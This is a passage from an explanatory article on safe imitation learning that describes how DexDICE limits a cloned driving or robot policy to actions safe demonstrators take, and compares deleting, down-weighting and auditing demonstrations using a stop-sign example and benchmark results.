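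An older approach adds a penalty for departing from d_S, which pulls the policy towards doing everything as often as the safe demonstrators do, including dawdling. DexDICE's constraint only limits the policy to things the safe demonstrators sometimes do. If careful drivers pull away briskly one time in twenty, the policy may do so every time.

To apply the constraint, DexDICE has to decide which pairs the safe demonstrators' behaviour covers, including pairs that don't appear in their few recordings. It trains a classifier to tell the safe recordings from a large unlabelled collection. If a share η of that collection is safe behaviour and the rest, d_N, is unsafe, then

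d_N/d_S = [1/(1 − η)] · d_U/d_S − η/(1 − η)

The left side increases with d_U/d_S, so ranking pairs by how typical they are of the safe set relative to the unlabelled set gives the same order as comparing safe with unsafe behaviour directly. As with the marked recordings, this ranking doesn't require knowing η.

The developer then chooses a fraction κ, and DexDICE sets the passing score so that less than that fraction of the pairs in the safe recordings fail. Seo and colleagues used κ = 0.01 for every benchmark task. Finally, DexDICE clones the unlabelled collection, giving most weight to pairs that pass the test and are typical of the high performers.

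### What the guarantee requires

Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to pairs that pass the test never enters the unsafe region. They define that region as everything in the unlabelled collection that the safe demonstrators would never do. Avoiding it means avoiding real danger only if everything the safe demonstrators do is safe.

The proof also requires the classifier to be accurate everywhere, with an error less than half the gap between the scores of clearly safe pairs and the score of zero that unsafe pairs should get. κ must be large enough to cut off the safe pairs whose scores are too low to distinguish from those of unsafe pairs. The pairs used to set the passing score must be independent draws, but successive moments of one drive are not independent. These conditions are for safety. The policy can copy fast behavior only if the safe and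 fast demonstrators overlap enough for some policy to stay within what both do.

The guarantee does not cover the policy that DexDICE actually trains, because that policy's Gaussian output gives every action some probability. Replacing each proposed action with a nearby one that passes the test reduces the problem, but the car may reach a state where no action passes.

### Thirty-eight tasks and one mobile robot

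The benchmark has 38 simulated tasks, each with a reward and a limit on unsafe events. For each task, DexDICE received ten safe recordings, ten high-performing ones and the full unlabelled dataset.

| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Tasks with the best reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high performers | 5 | 1 |
| Cloning only pairs that pass the safety test | 19 | 5 |
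| Penalty for departing from the safe set | 32 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |

*Results on 38 tasks, with ties counted for each method, from Seo and colleagues.*

DexDICE was about as safe as the penalty method and more often performed best, as expected if the penalty makes policies copy the safe demonstrators' slowness. Seo and colleagues used the true rewards and safety costs to choose the recordings for the two sets, so the results assume that someone can recognise ten safe recordings. In separate tests, DexDICE struggled when it had only two safe recordings, and when only 5 percent of the high performers' recordings were also safe.

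Another test of DexDICE used a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One operator drove it with a joystick, recording ten fast and possibly unsafe runs, ten slow and careful ones, and 94 others. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from only the ten careful runs took 36.0 seconds, failed twice and spent 3.8 percent of its time too close. With only ten trials, though, a robot that failed one time in four would still have a 6 percent chance of a perfect record.

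The same operator recorded both sets, so the method doesn't depend on finding careful people. A company could ask its existing operators to do some runs as carefully as they can.

### DexDICE at a stop sign

If every driver in the safe set always stops, the set contains no examples of rolling across the line, so rolling should fail DexDICE's test. The policy can still copy the fast drivers' approach at speeds careful drivers also use, and it can pull away as fast as any careful driver does. Six in ten drivers roll, but that doesn't change the result, because the choice of safe recordings already determines which group is right.

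The result changes if the four careful drivers stop only 95 percent of the time. Rolling now belongs to the safe set, and the constraint does not account for how rarely it occurs. In the simplified example with only two actions, rolls make up 5 percent of the safe pairs, so they pass the test with κ = 0.01. The policy then matches the fast drivers as closely as it can and rolls through 95 percent of stop signs.

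Raising κ to 0.06 would exclude the rolls, since they have the lowest scores in the safe set. In a real dataset, stop signs would make up a tiny share of the pairs, so even a small κ might exclude the rolls if the classifier scored them low enough. But rare, harmless pairs would also score low and might be excluded instead. Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE tolerates moderate contamination of the safe recordings. It would still be wise to check those recordings one by one for lapses, particularly in situations where the fast drivers are known to misbehave.

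### Dropping people, dropping acts or lowering their weight

Once a developer has an estimate of who or what is unsafe, the simplest response is to delete those people's recordings. How much this hurts the clone's performance depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the recordings were enough for robomimic's cube-lifting task, but removing almost any recordings from its Square task made the clone worse. Guo and colleagues had also found the weaker operators' Square recordings worth keeping. Yet Xu and colleagues discarded half of the recordings for each of robomimic's four tasks and raised average success from 52 to 75 percent. They were fine-tuning a model already trained on other robot data, which may make lost coverage less harmful. Chen and colleagues warn that filtering reduces the range of states a policy can handle, and recommend it only for the final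 stage of training.

Lowering people's weight can preserve coverage that deletion destroys. Give demonstrator i a weight wᵢ, and let nᵢ be the number of times that person visited state s. The pooled policy becomes

π(a | s) = Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σᵢ wᵢnᵢ

In the example with six drivers who roll and four who stop, giving the six a weight of 0.1 reduces rolling from 59 to 17 percent, and deleting them reduces it to 5 percent. But if only those six ever skidded, their common weight of 0.1 cancels out of the formula in a skid, and the policy learns to recover as they did. Deleting the six would leave it no demonstrations of skids to learn from. A small weight therefore keeps reckless drivers as a fallback for situations that careful drivers never recorded.

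The cancellation also applies to their mistakes, so the clone copies those mistakes in those situations no matter how small their weight is. A real network will learn less from lightly weighted examples than the formula implies. Conditioning the policy on the careful group, as described earlier, also keeps the data and has similar drawbacks.

Dropping individual acts instead of people keeps even more data, but it requires a way to identify which acts to drop. The evidence so far suggests that this reduces performance only slightly. Demo-SCORE achieved 93.4 percent success when it discarded parts of demonstrations and 94.4 percent when it discarded whole ones. SafeMIL gave similar results on two tasks whether it weighted whole recordings or single acts.

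It can be hard to decide where an unsafe act begins. If a developer deletes only the moment when a driver rolls across the stop line, the recording still shows the driver approaching too fast to stop. The clone would learn that approach and reach the line at a speed for which it has no good example. The deletion has to start where careful drivers would have begun to brake.

### Excluding careful people by mistake

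In the ten-driver example, wrongly deleting one of the four careful drivers raises the share of rolling from 59 to 65 percent, while correctly deleting one of the six who roll lowers it only to 55 percent. A deletion therefore reduces rolling on average only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being correct, which is the chance that a driver picked at random rolls. A mistaken deletion raises the share of rolling more when the careful minority is smaller.

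Filters that reward consistency are prone to this mistake. In the recycling-bin test, two methods that took demonstration quality into account rated the pick-and-place recordings lower because they varied more. The resulting clones kept sliding the bin, even though pick-and-place, the minority method, was the one that worked. Careful drivers could also look inconsistent, because how long they wait at the line depends on the traffic.

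A narrow set of trusted demonstrations can also lead a filter to exclude good ones. Operators in robomimic's Square task move the nut in three main ways, which Xu and colleagues call left, front and right. When the trusted set contained only right-hand demonstrations, RoboDrop wrongly removed seven of the 17 proficient left-hand ones. When the set covered all three ways, it removed three of 15. The clone's success rate barely changed (61.3 against 63.7 percent), but it would not reliably show the harm if the removed demonstrations had been the careful ones.

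### Checking a few recordings from each group

Before acting on a grouping, a developer can have someone watch a few recordings from each group and mark the unsafe ones. LEOS-IL includes a small audit of this kind, in which an expert answers five questions. Alternatively, the reviewer can spend the same effort on recordings picked at random from the whole collection.

In the earlier collection of 1,000 recordings, each covering five junctions, 20 come from reckless drivers who roll through 90 percent of stop signs. A random sample of 20 recordings has only a 33 percent chance of including a reckless driver. If a model has correctly separated the reckless drivers from the rest, watching ten recordings from each group would make the difference obvious, because nearly all ten from the small group would show the driver rolling through most of the stop signs. Ten recordings would usually also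 be enough to show if the small group instead consisted of relaxed drivers or people with faulty cameras.

A few recordings per group are not enough to find rare violations. In the earlier example of people who commit one violation in 100 episodes, 300 of their episodes would contain three violations on average, compared with 0.4 in 300 episodes picked at random from everyone. Auditing by group is therefore about seven times as efficient, but only if the model has been able to group these people correctly by some more common habit.

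Random labelling does not depend on the grouping, so it can reveal unsafe behaviour that the model has merged into the majority. It also directly estimates the overall rate of unsafe behaviour. An audit can estimate this rate too, by weighting each group's result by the group's size, but the estimate may be less precise. If a developer uses 50 of 100 labels on a group that makes up 2 percent of the collection, and membership of that group turns out to be unrelated to safety, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 52 random labels. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size avoids this loss but puts only two in the small group. A sensible compromise is to label some recordings at random and use the remaining labels on the groups that the developer is considering excluding or trusting.

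Trusting a group of demonstrators requires more checking than excluding one, at least for DexDICE, because a single lapse in the safe set can lead the policy to learn an unwanted habit. If nine in ten of a group's recordings are clean, ten picked at random have a 35 percent chance of all being clean. A developer who wants to use them as the safe set should watch each one in full.
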